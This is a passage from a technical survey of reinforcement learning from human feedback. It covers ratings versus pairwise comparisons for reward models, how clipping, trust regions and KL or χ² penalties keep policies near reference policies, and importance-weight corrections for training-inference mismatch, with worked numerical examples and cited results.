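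Three equally likely verdicts (first, second, equal) would disagree 67% of the time if they were unrelated, so this figure looks alarming, but it includes every pair in which only one method produced a tie. About 80% of the ratings fell on the three values above 4, so many ties probably reflect a coarse scale rather than a change of mind. People also disagree when they all use the same method. A fourth annotator's comparisons matched those of the first three 62.7% of the time, with half credit where only one side called a tie. The inconsistent pairs were mostly close in quality. Some of the conflict was real, though, as when annotators rated the denser response higher but preferred the more accurate one when they saw both.

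Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, using only GPT-3.5's judgements, and used each to pick the best of several Alpaca responses. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 points over plain Alpaca, and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively. Comparison labels therefore look clearly better only when the evaluation also uses comparisons, as most evaluations in the field do.

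Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) matched the data more closely in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators saw two responses to a prompt, rated each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. At least three people judged most pairs. The strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Much of the contrast with the earlier study probably arose because the annotators saw both responses while rating and the researchers averaged several people's verdicts. Comparisons still added detail, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores had a consistent winner.

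The team then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of label and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each involve choosing the better of two responses.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with stronger preferences weighted more heavily | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

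The 0.3-point gap between ratings and weighted comparisons is smaller than the sampling error of a test this size. The larger gap between the second and third rows suggests that it is worth recording the strength of a preference, which an ordinary comparison label leaves out. RewardBench only tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, so its scores don't reflect what ratings show about how good each response is.

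Wang and colleagues also let annotators declare both responses invalid, which answers the complaint that a comparison can't express that both are bad. They then excluded those labels from training because the Bradley–Terry loss can't use them. Filtering out outlying verdicts, disputed pairs and near-ties raised agreement on the preferences from 0.49 to 0.88 (weighted κ, where 0 is chance). The experiment therefore covers ratings and comparisons under good conditions, and gives little indication of what a reward model would learn from users who each rate one response and never see another.

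### What the second response adds

Work on language models as judges suggests that seeing a second response matters more than the form of the judge's answer. *MENLO* (2025) had models grade how native-like responses in 47 languages were, either one at a time or two side by side. The models gave scores in both cases, but they identified the preferred response up to 18 percentage points more accurately when they saw two. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped much less than adding a second response. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reward models that assess robots, with a correlation with human preferences of 0.55 for pairwise judgements and 0.42 for single scores. Both results are about models rather than human raters, but they agree with what the aesthetic ratings showed for people.

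Comparisons have not made human judgement much more uniform. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, about as often as the 2020 and InstructGPT labellers. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each response to open-ended questions and found that raters disagreed far more on some responses than on others. Where tastes differ, a single label of either kind depends mainly on who gave it.

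### Scores with an anchor

Absolute scores have regained the most ground where their meaning does not depend on a person's private scale. The clearest case is automatic answer checking, which now dominates the training of reasoning. A program applies the same standard to every response, so Ziegler and colleagues' reasons for abandoning ratings do not apply. Binary labels for single responses are also used outside checkable tasks, in methods such as KTO, which trains on "good" and "bad" marks without pairs.

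Rubrics follow a 2019 suggestion by Ziegler and colleagues to ask people what was wrong with a summary, because two people who disagree about its worst flaw may still agree that each flaw exists. Comparisons can still help produce rubrics. In the study of research reports, researchers used the experts' comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics, and the rubrics matched the experts' preferences on 65.7% of new pairs.

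For tasks without a checkable answer, practice is mixed. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method against baselines in which a language model scores responses on a fixed scale, applies a rubric, or compares them with a high-quality reference answer. Using the same reference for every response provides a fixed point of comparison, which is missing when two arbitrary responses are compared. Human evaluation can also combine formats, as in *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, where evaluators scored two responses from 1 to 5, could mark common faults, and then gave a preference. Lambert still considers preference data so rich that it is hard to replace, but he counts the cost and complexity of collecting it among its main problems.

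Training on checked answers still keeps the main statistical benefit of comparing. GRPO scores several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each score, which removes the effect of the prompt's difficulty without anyone comparing answers. A feedback log normally doesn't have a group of answers to the same prompt, so it has no such average to subtract.

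## Do clipping, trust regions and KL penalties do the same job?

Methods that learn from logged feedback cap importance weights, PPO clips a probability ratio, and RLHF subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. All three use the ratio of one policy's probability to another's to keep a new policy near an older one. They differ in which older policy they use and in the error each is meant to prevent.

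### What each mechanism stays close to

| Mechanism | Stays close to | Guards against | Computed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped importance weights | The logging policy μ | A few heavily weighted entries dominating the estimate | Logged responses |
| Trust region | π_old, which changes with every batch | A step too large for the approximation behind it | Responses from π_old |
| KL penalty | The fixed reference policy π_ref | Reward-model errors and loss of fluent text | Responses from the current policy |

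In learning from logged feedback, clipping can't stop probability from moving to text that no user has ever seen, because the objective includes only logged responses. RLHF computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy, so it penalizes strange new text as soon as the policy starts to produce it.

The mechanisms also differ in whether more data justifies loosening them. The variance of an IPS estimate shrinks as the log grows, so a developer with a larger log can let the policy move further from μ. Drawing more samples is no reason to lower β, because a reward model's errors stay the same however many responses it scores.

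### Variance as a distance

The χ² divergence connects the variance of importance weights with the distance between policies:

χ²(π ‖ μ) = average, over y drawn from μ, of (w − 1)².

Because the weights average 1, χ² is their variance, and the mean squared weight equals 1 + χ². In the three-response example, μ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the new policy gives them 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The mean squared weight is 5.4, so χ² is 4.4.

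If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the variance of one entry's contribution to an IPS estimate can't exceed the mean squared weight. A penalty on variance therefore acts much like a penalty on χ². Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023) used this relation in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* to train search rankings from clicks. Their penalty makes the system fall back on the logging policy when there are few clicks. A complete ranking, like a long text, is so improbable that its weight is useless, so they compared how likely users were to look at each document under the two policies.

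A policy can have zero variance and still be very far from μ. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, note that this happens when the policy avoids every logged response. Such a policy also has an estimated reward of zero, so training does not favor it when rewards are positive. The χ² result of Faury and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is separate because it compares reweighted versions of the log with the log itself rather than π with μ.

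KL divergence is the average of log w over responses drawn from π. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the average of w over π equals the average of w² over μ, so

KL(π ‖ μ) ≤ log(1 + χ²(π ‖ μ)).

In the example, KL is 0.96, below the limit of 1.69. Because of this limit, a bound on χ² also bounds KL, but the converse is false. Suppose a policy assigns 1% probability to a response that μ produces once in a trillion times, and otherwise copies μ. Its KL divergence is only about 0.22, but its mean squared weight is about 100 million.

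### Staying near the logging policy

London and Sandler reach the advice to stay near μ by a different route, PAC-Bayesian theory. This theory limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The limit depends on how far training has moved a distribution over the model's parameters from a prior, which the developer must choose without looking at the training data. London and Sandler centre the prior on the logging policy's parameters, θ_μ. For a simple class of policies, the resulting limit suggests maximising

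(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / max{pᵢ, τ} − λ ‖θ − θ_μ‖²,

where θ contains the new policy's parameters and τ is a lower limit on the propensities. In the theory, λ is proportional to 1/(τ(n − 1)), so doubling the log roughly halves the pull towards the logging policy.

The KL divergence in this argument compares distributions over parameters, whereas RLHF's penalty compares distributions over responses. London and Sandler study policies whose scores are linear in the parameters, and for these policies a small distance between parameters guarantees a small divergence between the response distributions. Neural networks have no such simple guarantee. The theoretical bound can also contain a term that grows with the number of parameters, which makes it too loose to guarantee much for a large language model.

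London and Sandler tested the method by simulating logs from two sets of labelled images. Pulling the parameters towards the logging policy worked better than the usual pull towards zero whenever the logging policy was better than random choice. It was also competitive with the variance penalty of Swaminathan and Joachims, and took less computation. The results changed little when they treated the logging policy as unknown and set θ_μ to the parameters of a model trained to imitate the logged choices.

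### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises

Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ].

Suppose one moves a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. The objective rises if r − β log(π / π_ref) is larger for the response that gains probability. At the optimum no such move helps, so this quantity must have the same value c for every response. Solving for π gives

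π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − c) / β), or π* ∝ π_ref exp(r / β).

The constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. A very large β keeps the policy very close to π_ref, and a very small β puts nearly all the probability on the response with the highest reward.

With π_ref = μ and β = 0.2 in the example, the best policy is about (0.29, 0.29, 0.42) for A, B and C. For each action, the reward minus β times the log of the probability ratio π/μ is 0.574. For example, C has a reward of 1.0 and is 8.4 times as probable as under μ, which gives 1.0 − 0.2 · ln 8.4 = 0.574.

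Clipping leads to a different policy. With M = 5 and an unlimited log, the clipped IPS estimate is

0.4 · min{3.5, π(A)} + 0.6 · min{1.25, π(B)} + 1.0 · min{0.25, π(C)}.

Raising C's probability increases the estimate only up to a probability of 0.25. The remaining probability increases the estimate most when assigned to B, so the maximum is at (0, 0.75, 0.25). A penalty of 0.05 · χ² gives a third policy with nearly the same value.

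| Objective | Best policy (A, B, C) | True value | KL from μ | Mean squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped IPS, M = 5 | (0, 0.75, 0.25) | 0.70 | 1.23 | 3.5 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | (0.29, 0.29, 0.42) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 4.0 |
| χ² penalty, weight 0.05 | (0.14, 0.55, 0.31) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 3.2 |

The clipped policy is almost twice as far from μ in KL divergence as the KL-penalised policy, but its mean squared weight is lower. A developer using the log to estimate each policy's value to within a typical error of 0.1 therefore needs about 160 entries for the clipped policy and about 320 for the KL-penalised one.

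The clipped policy also never gives A, the response that users saw 70% of the time. A cap limits how far a response's probability can rise, but the probability can still fall to zero. A KL penalty keeps it above zero. As A's probability approaches zero, the logarithm of its ratio falls without limit, so restoring a little probability to A always improves the objective. In a language model, this helps preserve ordinary ways of answering that earn no special reward.

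### Three places to clip

London and Sandler clip the propensity, whereas Swaminathan and Joachims clip the whole ratio. A programmer can also compute the clipped ratio, treat it as a constant and multiply the usual gradient by it. If τ = 1/M, an entry's weight can't exceed M under any of the three methods, but the methods differ in how entries affect training.

Clipping the propensity reduces the estimated reward of a rare response by a constant factor. With τ = 0.2, each logged C counts only a quarter as much as it should, so C's estimated reward is 0.25, which is lower than B's. The gradient for C never vanishes, but it is too weak for the policy to learn to prefer C.

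Clipping the ratio inside the objective leaves C's reward intact until its weight reaches 5, after which the gradient is zero.

Holding the clipped ratio constant changes what happens past the cap. The gradient of w is w ∇ log π, so without clipping there is no difference between differentiating the ratio and using it as a multiplier. With clipping, each entry contributes

rᵢ · min{M, wᵢ} · ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ),

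and training still pushes C up with a weight of 5 when its actual weight is higher. In the example, C's pull then weakens gradually as its probability grows and balances B's when C reaches about 0.42.

| What the cap of 5 applies to | Gradient past the cap | Policy that training reaches | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The propensity (τ = 0.2) | No cut-off, but weaker for rare responses | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
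| The ratio, inside the objective | Zero | (0, 0.75, 0.25) | 0.70 |
| The ratio, as a constant multiplier | Continues with a weight of 5 | (0, 0.58, 0.42) | 0.77 |

These results assume an unlimited log, a flexible policy and no baseline, and other rewards could produce a different ranking. The results still show that "clipped at 5" doesn't fully describe a method.

Gradients can also vanish when w is close to zero. This happens when training has made a good logged response very improbable, so its high reward hardly affects the next update. London and Sandler's second objective replaces π with log π, which removes w from the gradient, so these responses still affect the update. In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, a doctoral thesis on recommendation and similar problems, Aouali (2026) argues that difficulties like this matter more than the accuracy of the reward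 estimate when there are very many possible actions. In his experiments, which had up to a million actions, objectives based on log probabilities consistently did better than more sophisticated estimators.

### What a trust region protects

PPO descends from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm from 2015. Both use the advantage δ, which is a reward minus the reward expected beforehand. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, restate the guarantee behind TRPO for language models. With V(π_old) written out, it is

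V(π) ≥ V(π_old) + average, over y drawn from π_old, of w δ − K · max_x KL(π_old ‖ π),

where w is now π / π_old and K is a constant. If a step raises the right-hand side above V(π_old), the new policy is certain to be better than the old one. The guarantee assumes exact averages, which a finite batch cannot provide.

For a complete response, the average of w δ is exactly the improvement, so the only error in estimating it is sampling noise. But PPO usually applies the ratio to one token at a time, so the beginning of each response still comes from π_old, even though the new policy might begin differently.

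Suppose the old policy starts 90% of its responses with one opening, which leads to an average reward of 0.5, and the other 10% with a second opening, which leads to 0.6. An update raises the reward after the common opening to 1.0 by improving the continuation, but it also switches entirely to the rare opening, which had the higher average under the old policy. The token-level calculation adds both improvements to the old value of 0.51 and gives 1.05. The true value is only 0.6, because the model no longer uses the opening whose continuation it improved. Small steps avoid most of this error because they barely change how often the model uses each opening.

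TRPO and RLHF also take the KL divergence in opposite directions. TRPO averages over responses from π_old, so its divergence becomes infinite if the new policy gives one of them zero probability. If the new policy instead moves half of the probability to text that π_old never produces, the divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69. RLHF's penalty would be infinite in that case because it averages over the new policy's responses. The improvement guarantee holds for both directions, as Jia and colleagues point out, but only RLHF's direction strongly discourages text that π_old never produces.

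### PPO's one-sided clip

PPO replaces the explicit limit with a simpler objective for each token:

min{ w δ, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) δ },

where clip moves w to the nearest value in the allowed range and ε is typically 0.2. For a token that did better than expected, this equals δ · min{w, 1 + ε}, which has the same form as clipped IPS with a cap of 1.2. For one that did worse, it equals δ · max{w, 1 − ε}, so making the token less probable stops helping once its probability has fallen by 20%.

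PPO's clip is one-sided, acting only when the policy has already moved in the desired direction. If a bad token has become 1.5 times as probable, PPO still pushes its probability down at full strength. An ordinary cap of 1.2 on the weight would switch off the gradient, and the token would stay too probable. The same can happen when learning from a log if a developer combines a simple cap with a baseline, which makes some rewards negative.

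PPO's clip removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio further outside the range, but updates for other tokens change the same network and can still push that ratio well past the limit. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) cites earlier experiments which found that other implementation details, rather than the clip, kept the policy near π_old.

Colletti and Holzinger show that the clip can be written as a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. A penalty on KL(π_old ‖ π), estimated from samples, adds β log π(y) to the objective for each sampled y. They set β to zero where PPO keeps the gradient and to −w δ where the clip removes it. If δ = 1 and w = 1.3, for instance, β is −1.3, and the penalty's gradient exactly cancels the reward's.

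This identity holds at every step, so the two versions produced indistinguishable training curves on five simulated robot tasks. But an ordinary KL penalty has a positive coefficient and raises the probability of everything π_old sampled. In this identity the coefficient is negative for good actions, because Colletti and Holzinger chose it to cancel the reward gradient. The identity therefore doesn't show that clipping keeps KL small, though it is useful for designing gentler versions of the clip, such as one in which the coefficient changes gradually.

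Jia and colleagues start from a real KL limit and ask what clip it would imply. By the same derivation as for RLHF, a step with a KL penalty of weight η towards π_old leads to

π ∝ π_old exp(δ / η),

so a response with a larger advantage should gain proportionally more probability. PPO's fixed clip ignores this. In a group of eight answers to a mathematics problem, a correct answer has an advantage of 7/8 if it is the only one, and of 1/8 if seven are correct. Jia and colleagues therefore widened the clip for correct answers to problems that the model rarely solved. One small reasoning model then solved 44.0% of the problems in a 2024 competition on average, compared with 41.3% with fixed clipping. The test has only 30 problems, but the method also improved results on other models and benchmarks.

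### Small steps add up

At the very start of training, the three older policies can be the same model. If a developer also takes small steps, the choice of divergence hardly matters, because for weights near 1

KL(π ‖ μ) ≈ KL(μ ‖ π) ≈ ½ χ²(π ‖ μ).

One step with η = 2 in the three-response example gives a KL divergence of 0.0030, and half of χ² is 0.0032. For the new policy in the original example, they are 0.96 and 2.2, so the two values are no longer close when the policy changes more.

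As soon as the policy moves, the anchors separate. After each batch, π_old becomes the updated policy, and the next step starts from there. K steps of the kind that Jia and colleagues describe lead to

π_K ∝ π_0 exp(K r / η),

which is the optimum under a single KL penalty with β = η / K. Ten steps with η = 2 reach the same policy as a penalty of β = 0.2, at a divergence of 0.68 from the start. After 30 steps, C has a probability of almost 99% and the divergence is 2.9, although no single step exceeded 0.012. In this example the divergence can't exceed 3.0, because μ already gave C 5% of the time. A response that μ almost never gave would allow a far greater distance.

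A trust region on its own therefore controls how fast the policy changes but not where it ends up. If C's high reward is a mistake by the reward model, smaller steps only delay the policy's move towards C. A KL penalty towards a fixed π_ref does change where the policy ends up. When the penalty is added to every step, the sequence settles at π_ref exp(r / β), normalised. This is why InstructGPT used both PPO's clip and a KL penalty. If a developer periodically replaces π_ref with a newer policy, the penalty has less influence on where the policy ends up and begins to act like a slow trust region. Ackermann and colleagues made a change of this kind, and it accounted for most of their improvement on summaries, so a fixed π_ref isn't always the best choice.

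### Can a KL penalty replace importance weights?

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves that a KL penalty can sometimes make importance weights unnecessary, although the penalty doesn't recover the gradient that fresh samples would give.

The reason lies in the constant c. Suppose each logged response affects training in proportion to

r − β log(π / π_ref) − c,

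without any importance weight. At the KL-penalised optimum this is zero for A, B and C alike, so the policy stays where it is whichever responses the log contains. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives C, but entries with A and B still have different rewards. No single baseline can cancel all of them, so training without weights would move away from the best policy.

Importance weights correct the updates so that they still lead to the original optimum, while a KL penalty creates a new optimum that the log's unequal sampling doesn't affect. Cao and colleagues show that, for a broad class of updates, staying at the optimum requires either importance weights or a KL penalty. They choose the KL penalty because long responses make the weights so erratic.

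This method needs an estimate of c for every prompt. Cao and colleagues use the average over several responses to the same prompt. If the log has only one response per prompt, the average equals that response's own value, so the update is always zero. A developer could train another network to predict c, but its errors would affect every update. Cao and colleagues' first guarantee also requires the log to cover every policy that training might consider, so a KL penalty doesn't make up for missing responses.

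### KL control on logged conversations

An early language experiment shows what a KL penalty can achieve with logged conversations. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) let people chat online with more than 40 dialogue models over several months. They found explicit ratings impractical to collect at scale, so instead of relying on them, they computed rewards afterwards from signals in the conversations, such as the sentiment of people's replies and how long they kept chatting.

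They trained new models with Q-learning, in which a network predicts the total future reward of each possible next word. Q-learning builds its training targets from the highest prediction, which is often too high by chance. A system that interacts with people can try that word and discover the error, but one that learns from a fixed log can't. With 20,000 possible words at each step, such errors have many chances to occur.

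Jaques and colleagues addressed this by maximising

average reward / c′ − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref was a language model pre-trained on conversations. Multiplying by c′ shows that it has the same role as β. They reasoned that the penalty would favour replies that were realistic and also likely to occur in the log. It also rewards variety, which helps because dialogue models tend to collapse into a few stock replies. As a further precaution, they ran the prediction network several times with random parts switched off and used the lowest prediction.

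The team then deployed the models in live conversations, where KL control did better than both ordinary Q-learning from the log and a method that sampled candidate words from π_ref and chose the one with the highest predicted reward. The sampling method keeps the candidates realistic, but it doesn't use the reference probabilities to choose among them.

In this experiment, a single penalty had to keep the text fluent and the reward predictions reliable. It can do both only if π_ref resembles the systems that produced the log. More than 40 systems produced it, so the match was uncertain. Jaques and colleagues also proposed using a weighted average of several models as the reference. The method needed no propensities, but it wasn't compared with importance weighting, so the experiment can't show which approach makes better use of a log.

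### Why KL can be too weak

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the importance weight, while the reliability of offline data depends on the weight itself. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this mismatch partly causes over-optimisation on a fixed set of comparisons. They measure how well the data cover a policy by averaging π / π_ref over the policy's own responses, which again gives the mean squared weight. The limit on reward-model error from Tang and colleagues, given earlier, grows with the square root of the same number.

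Suppose π_ref gives a worthless response 0.1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1.0 but correctly scores every other response 0.5. With a KL penalty of β = 0.2, the best policy gives the worthless response 1.2% of the time, and with a χ² penalty of weight 0.05, it does so 0.6% of the time. Reducing both penalties to a quarter raises the rate to 96% with the KL penalty and 2.1% with the χ² penalty. The KL rate rises much more because a response's probability grows exponentially with its score under a KL penalty but only linearly under a χ² penalty.

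Some implementations weaken the KL penalty further by clipping the log ratio before averaging. Tang and colleagues show that this reduces sampling noise but adds an error that more data can't remove. For example, if a response has a log ratio of 20 and the clip is at 10, the penalty is half what it should be and doesn't grow if the log ratio rises further.

Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Under the weaker one, the amount of data needed depends on the worst-covered policy that training could choose, even if a good policy lies close to π_ref. Under the stronger one, it depends only on coverage of the policy the developer hopes to match, and the trained policy is never much worse than π_ref. The stronger guarantee requires pessimism, which means marking down policies whose rewards the data leave uncertain, as counterfactual risk minimization does for logged feedback.

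Their method, χ²-preference optimization, achieves the stronger guarantee with a small change to DPO. DPO implicitly scores a response as β log w, with w = π / π_ref. The new method combines KL and χ² penalties, which turns the score into

β (w + log w).

The added w has little effect when a response has become less probable, since it is then at most 1, but it dominates when a response has become much more probable. Suppose β = 0.1, the rejected response keeps its original probability, and training aims for a score gap of 1. DPO reaches this gap when the preferred response is about 22,000 times as probable as before, while the new method reaches it at 8.8 times. The formula keeps the logarithm because a χ² penalty alone can reduce a response's probability to zero, which would break the step that lets DPO work without a reward model.

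The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the compared responses came from π_ref. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can give the same guarantee for all forms of preference, which include cycles where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Long responses also pose a practical problem, because slight changes to each token make their weights enormous. A penalty that reacts strongly to a factor of 9 could then leave the policy almost no room to change.

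## Why are importance weights back in systems that sample afresh?

RLHF can do without importance weights when the policy in training draws its own responses, but in large training systems this is only approximately the case. One program generates the responses and another computes the updates, and the two give slightly different probabilities to the same token. The generating program also often runs an older copy of the model. It is therefore a kind of logging policy with a very recent log, and many developers now correct for the mismatch with clipped importance weights.

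### Two programs, two copies

Developers use a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, to generate text and a separate training engine to compute gradients. Both engines load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, which can change the sums because computers round the result of every operation. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compares the engines on a sentence that the model Qwen3-8B wrote about a competition problem. Most tokens had nearly the same probability in both. But after "The problem states", the inference engine continued with "that", while the training engine gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break. In training runs with a smaller model, the average difference in log probability was small, but the largest differences reached about 1.0, which is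 a factor of 2.7 in probability.

The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a rounding error can change which subnetworks process the token. *FP8-RL* (2026) explains that developers can reduce the mismatch by reusing the sampler's recorded choice of subnetworks in training, or by using a more precise number format.

Asynchronous training adds a second difference, because the sampling copy is older than the model being trained. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which generation took between about 70% and more than 90% of the time in a training step. A few long responses can delay a whole batch, so asynchronous systems let the trainer keep updating the model while they finish, and the model has changed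 by the time a response reaches the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides this lag into the updates that happen while the sampler is writing the response and those that happen while the finished response waits to be used for training.

### What each ratio corrects

For a single token, let μ be the probability the sampler gave it, π_old the probability the training engine gives it with the sampler's weights, and π the probability under the current weights. Then

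π / μ = (π_old / μ) · (π / π_old).

The mismatch ratio, π_old / μ, compares the training copy with the sampling copy at the same weights, so it corrects for numerical differences between the engines. The update ratio, π / π_old, corrects for the updates between the old policy and the current one. Suppose μ is 0.20, π_old is 0.25 and π is 0.275. The mismatch ratio is then 1.25, the update ratio is 1.1, and their product, the full importance weight, is 1.375.

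PPO already contains the update ratio and clips it. If the training engine computes π_old, PPO's ratio omits the mismatch even though the responses still come from μ, so the developer has to multiply by the mismatch ratio separately. Using the sampler's recorded probability as the denominator accounts for both differences, but numerical differences can then also trigger PPO's clip. In the example, the ratio of 1.375 exceeds the usual limit of 1.2, even though training has made the token only 10% more probable.

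When the sampler is stale, the choice of old policy in the ratio also matters. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tested a version of PPO whose π_old was the trainer just before each batch, not the trainer at the sampler's older weights. The lag then appeared in neither ratio, and accuracy fell to zero with or without PPO's clip.

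### Truncating, masking and rejecting

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, give formulas for the two common ways to control extreme weights. If ρ is the ratio, C the cap and δ the advantage, each sample contributes

truncated: min{C, ρ} · δ · ∇ log π

masked: ρ · δ · ∇ log π if ρ ≤ C, and zero otherwise.

Truncation is clipped IPS with the capped ratio treated as a constant multiplier. When ρ is the full ratio π / μ, masking gives the same gradient as putting the cap inside the IPS objective.

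The ratio can cover one token or the whole response. A token-level weight corrects the choice of the next token but not the text before it, which still comes from the sampler. A sequence-level weight corrects both, but it is the product of all the token ratios, so small differences can compound. Li and colleagues used a low-precision sampler whose log probabilities differed from the trainer's by about 0.02 per token. On long responses the differences added up to 8.9, a factor of about 7,300. Sequence-level methods therefore truncate the product or reject the whole response when the product is too large. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which prevents this growth but is no longer an exact correction. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) caps the average weight of a group of responses to the same prompt. Because importance weights average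 1, the group's average approaches 1 as the group grows, and the bias from capping it disappears.

A fixed cap also treats confident and uncertain tokens differently, as Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the engines disagree by 1 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the trainer gives the token the higher probability. If that probability is 0.1, the ratio is about 2.5, but if it is 0.99, the ratio is only 1.02. A cap of 2 therefore affects only the uncertain token, although the engines disagree equally about both. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability, which sets the same limit on the disagreement in log-odds for every token.

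They tested the methods by training three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics problems and averaging the accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. These are the results for the smaller Qwen model, over three runs each:

| Correction of the mismatch ratio | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 28.9 |
| None | 31.0 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 |
| Token-level truncation at 2 | 31.4 |
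| Token-level truncation at 1.13 | 8.9 |
| Token-level masking outside a fixed interval | 34.2 |
| Sequence-level truncation | 32.3 |
| Sequence-level masking | 31.2 |
| Cap that depends on confidence | 34.8 |

The new cap also had the highest average on the other two models, but the gains over no correction were only 1.3 and 1.6 points, and its lead over masking was often within the variation between runs. The clearest result is that truncation at 1.13, a tight fixed cap, left the model far worse than before training. It affected about as many tokens as the new cap, but mostly uncertain ones. A badly chosen correction can therefore do more harm than the mismatch it is meant to correct.

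### Training with the mismatch removed

Numerical mismatch between the inference and training engines can by itself make training collapse. This is hard to show in most systems, because the mismatch occurs together with policy updates and clipping. Zhong and colleagues isolated it by building VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems, using each batch for a single update so that the sampler was never out of date. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the validation reward 0.534.

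In a second experiment, they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, making several updates per batch. The training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, but with vLLM it eventually fell to nearly zero when the training engine computed π_old, and to about 0.4 when PPO's ratio used the sampler's probabilities.

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether corrections could make up for the mismatch. The best combination truncated each token's mismatch ratio and rejected responses whose total mismatch was too large, and it followed the VeXact run closely. Rejecting responses by the mismatch ratio worked better than using the full ratio, probably because the full ratio also includes the policy's intended movement, which PPO already limits.

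This is the best evidence that importance weights can nearly replace exact sampling, but it comes mainly from one small model on mathematics. Rejection also discards responses that might have been useful. Without an exact engine to compare against, developers have to choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

Weights also don't solve one problem. Training improves the policy as the training engine computes it, but the inference engine generates the next responses. In the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of sampled tokens became less likely when their advantage was positive or more likely when it was negative. With VeXact, none did. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) also made the two engines' probabilities identical, and reports faster learning and higher rewards on grade-school mathematics. But exact agreement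 requires both engines to perform their operations in a fixed order, which usually slows generation.

### When the sampler falls behind

Li and colleagues compared numerical mismatch and staleness in the same setting. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. One sampler used the current weights at low precision, and another used the initial weights throughout at normal precision.

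| Correction | Accuracy with low-precision sampler (%) | Accuracy with stale sampler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Importance weights truncated at 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| On-policy training, for comparison | 46.5 | 46.5 |

Score centering addresses a problem also found in learning from feedback logs, which is that adding a constant to the rewards changes what the policy learns. When a separate sampler generates the responses, a positive constant moves the policy towards the sampler and a negative one moves it away. GRPO's subtraction of the group average doesn't prevent this, because a response that has started well still has a better than average chance of success. Score centering subtracts the average update that the sampler's choices would produce.

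Truncated importance weights were enough for the low-precision sampler, whose error stayed about the same size throughout. But staleness grows with every update, and any error it causes in one update also affects the next. Li and colleagues tracked staleness with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the average squared weight. On Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, and truncated weights stopped working then. Final accuracy was 0.5%, compared with 33.4% before training and 57.6% with on-policy training.

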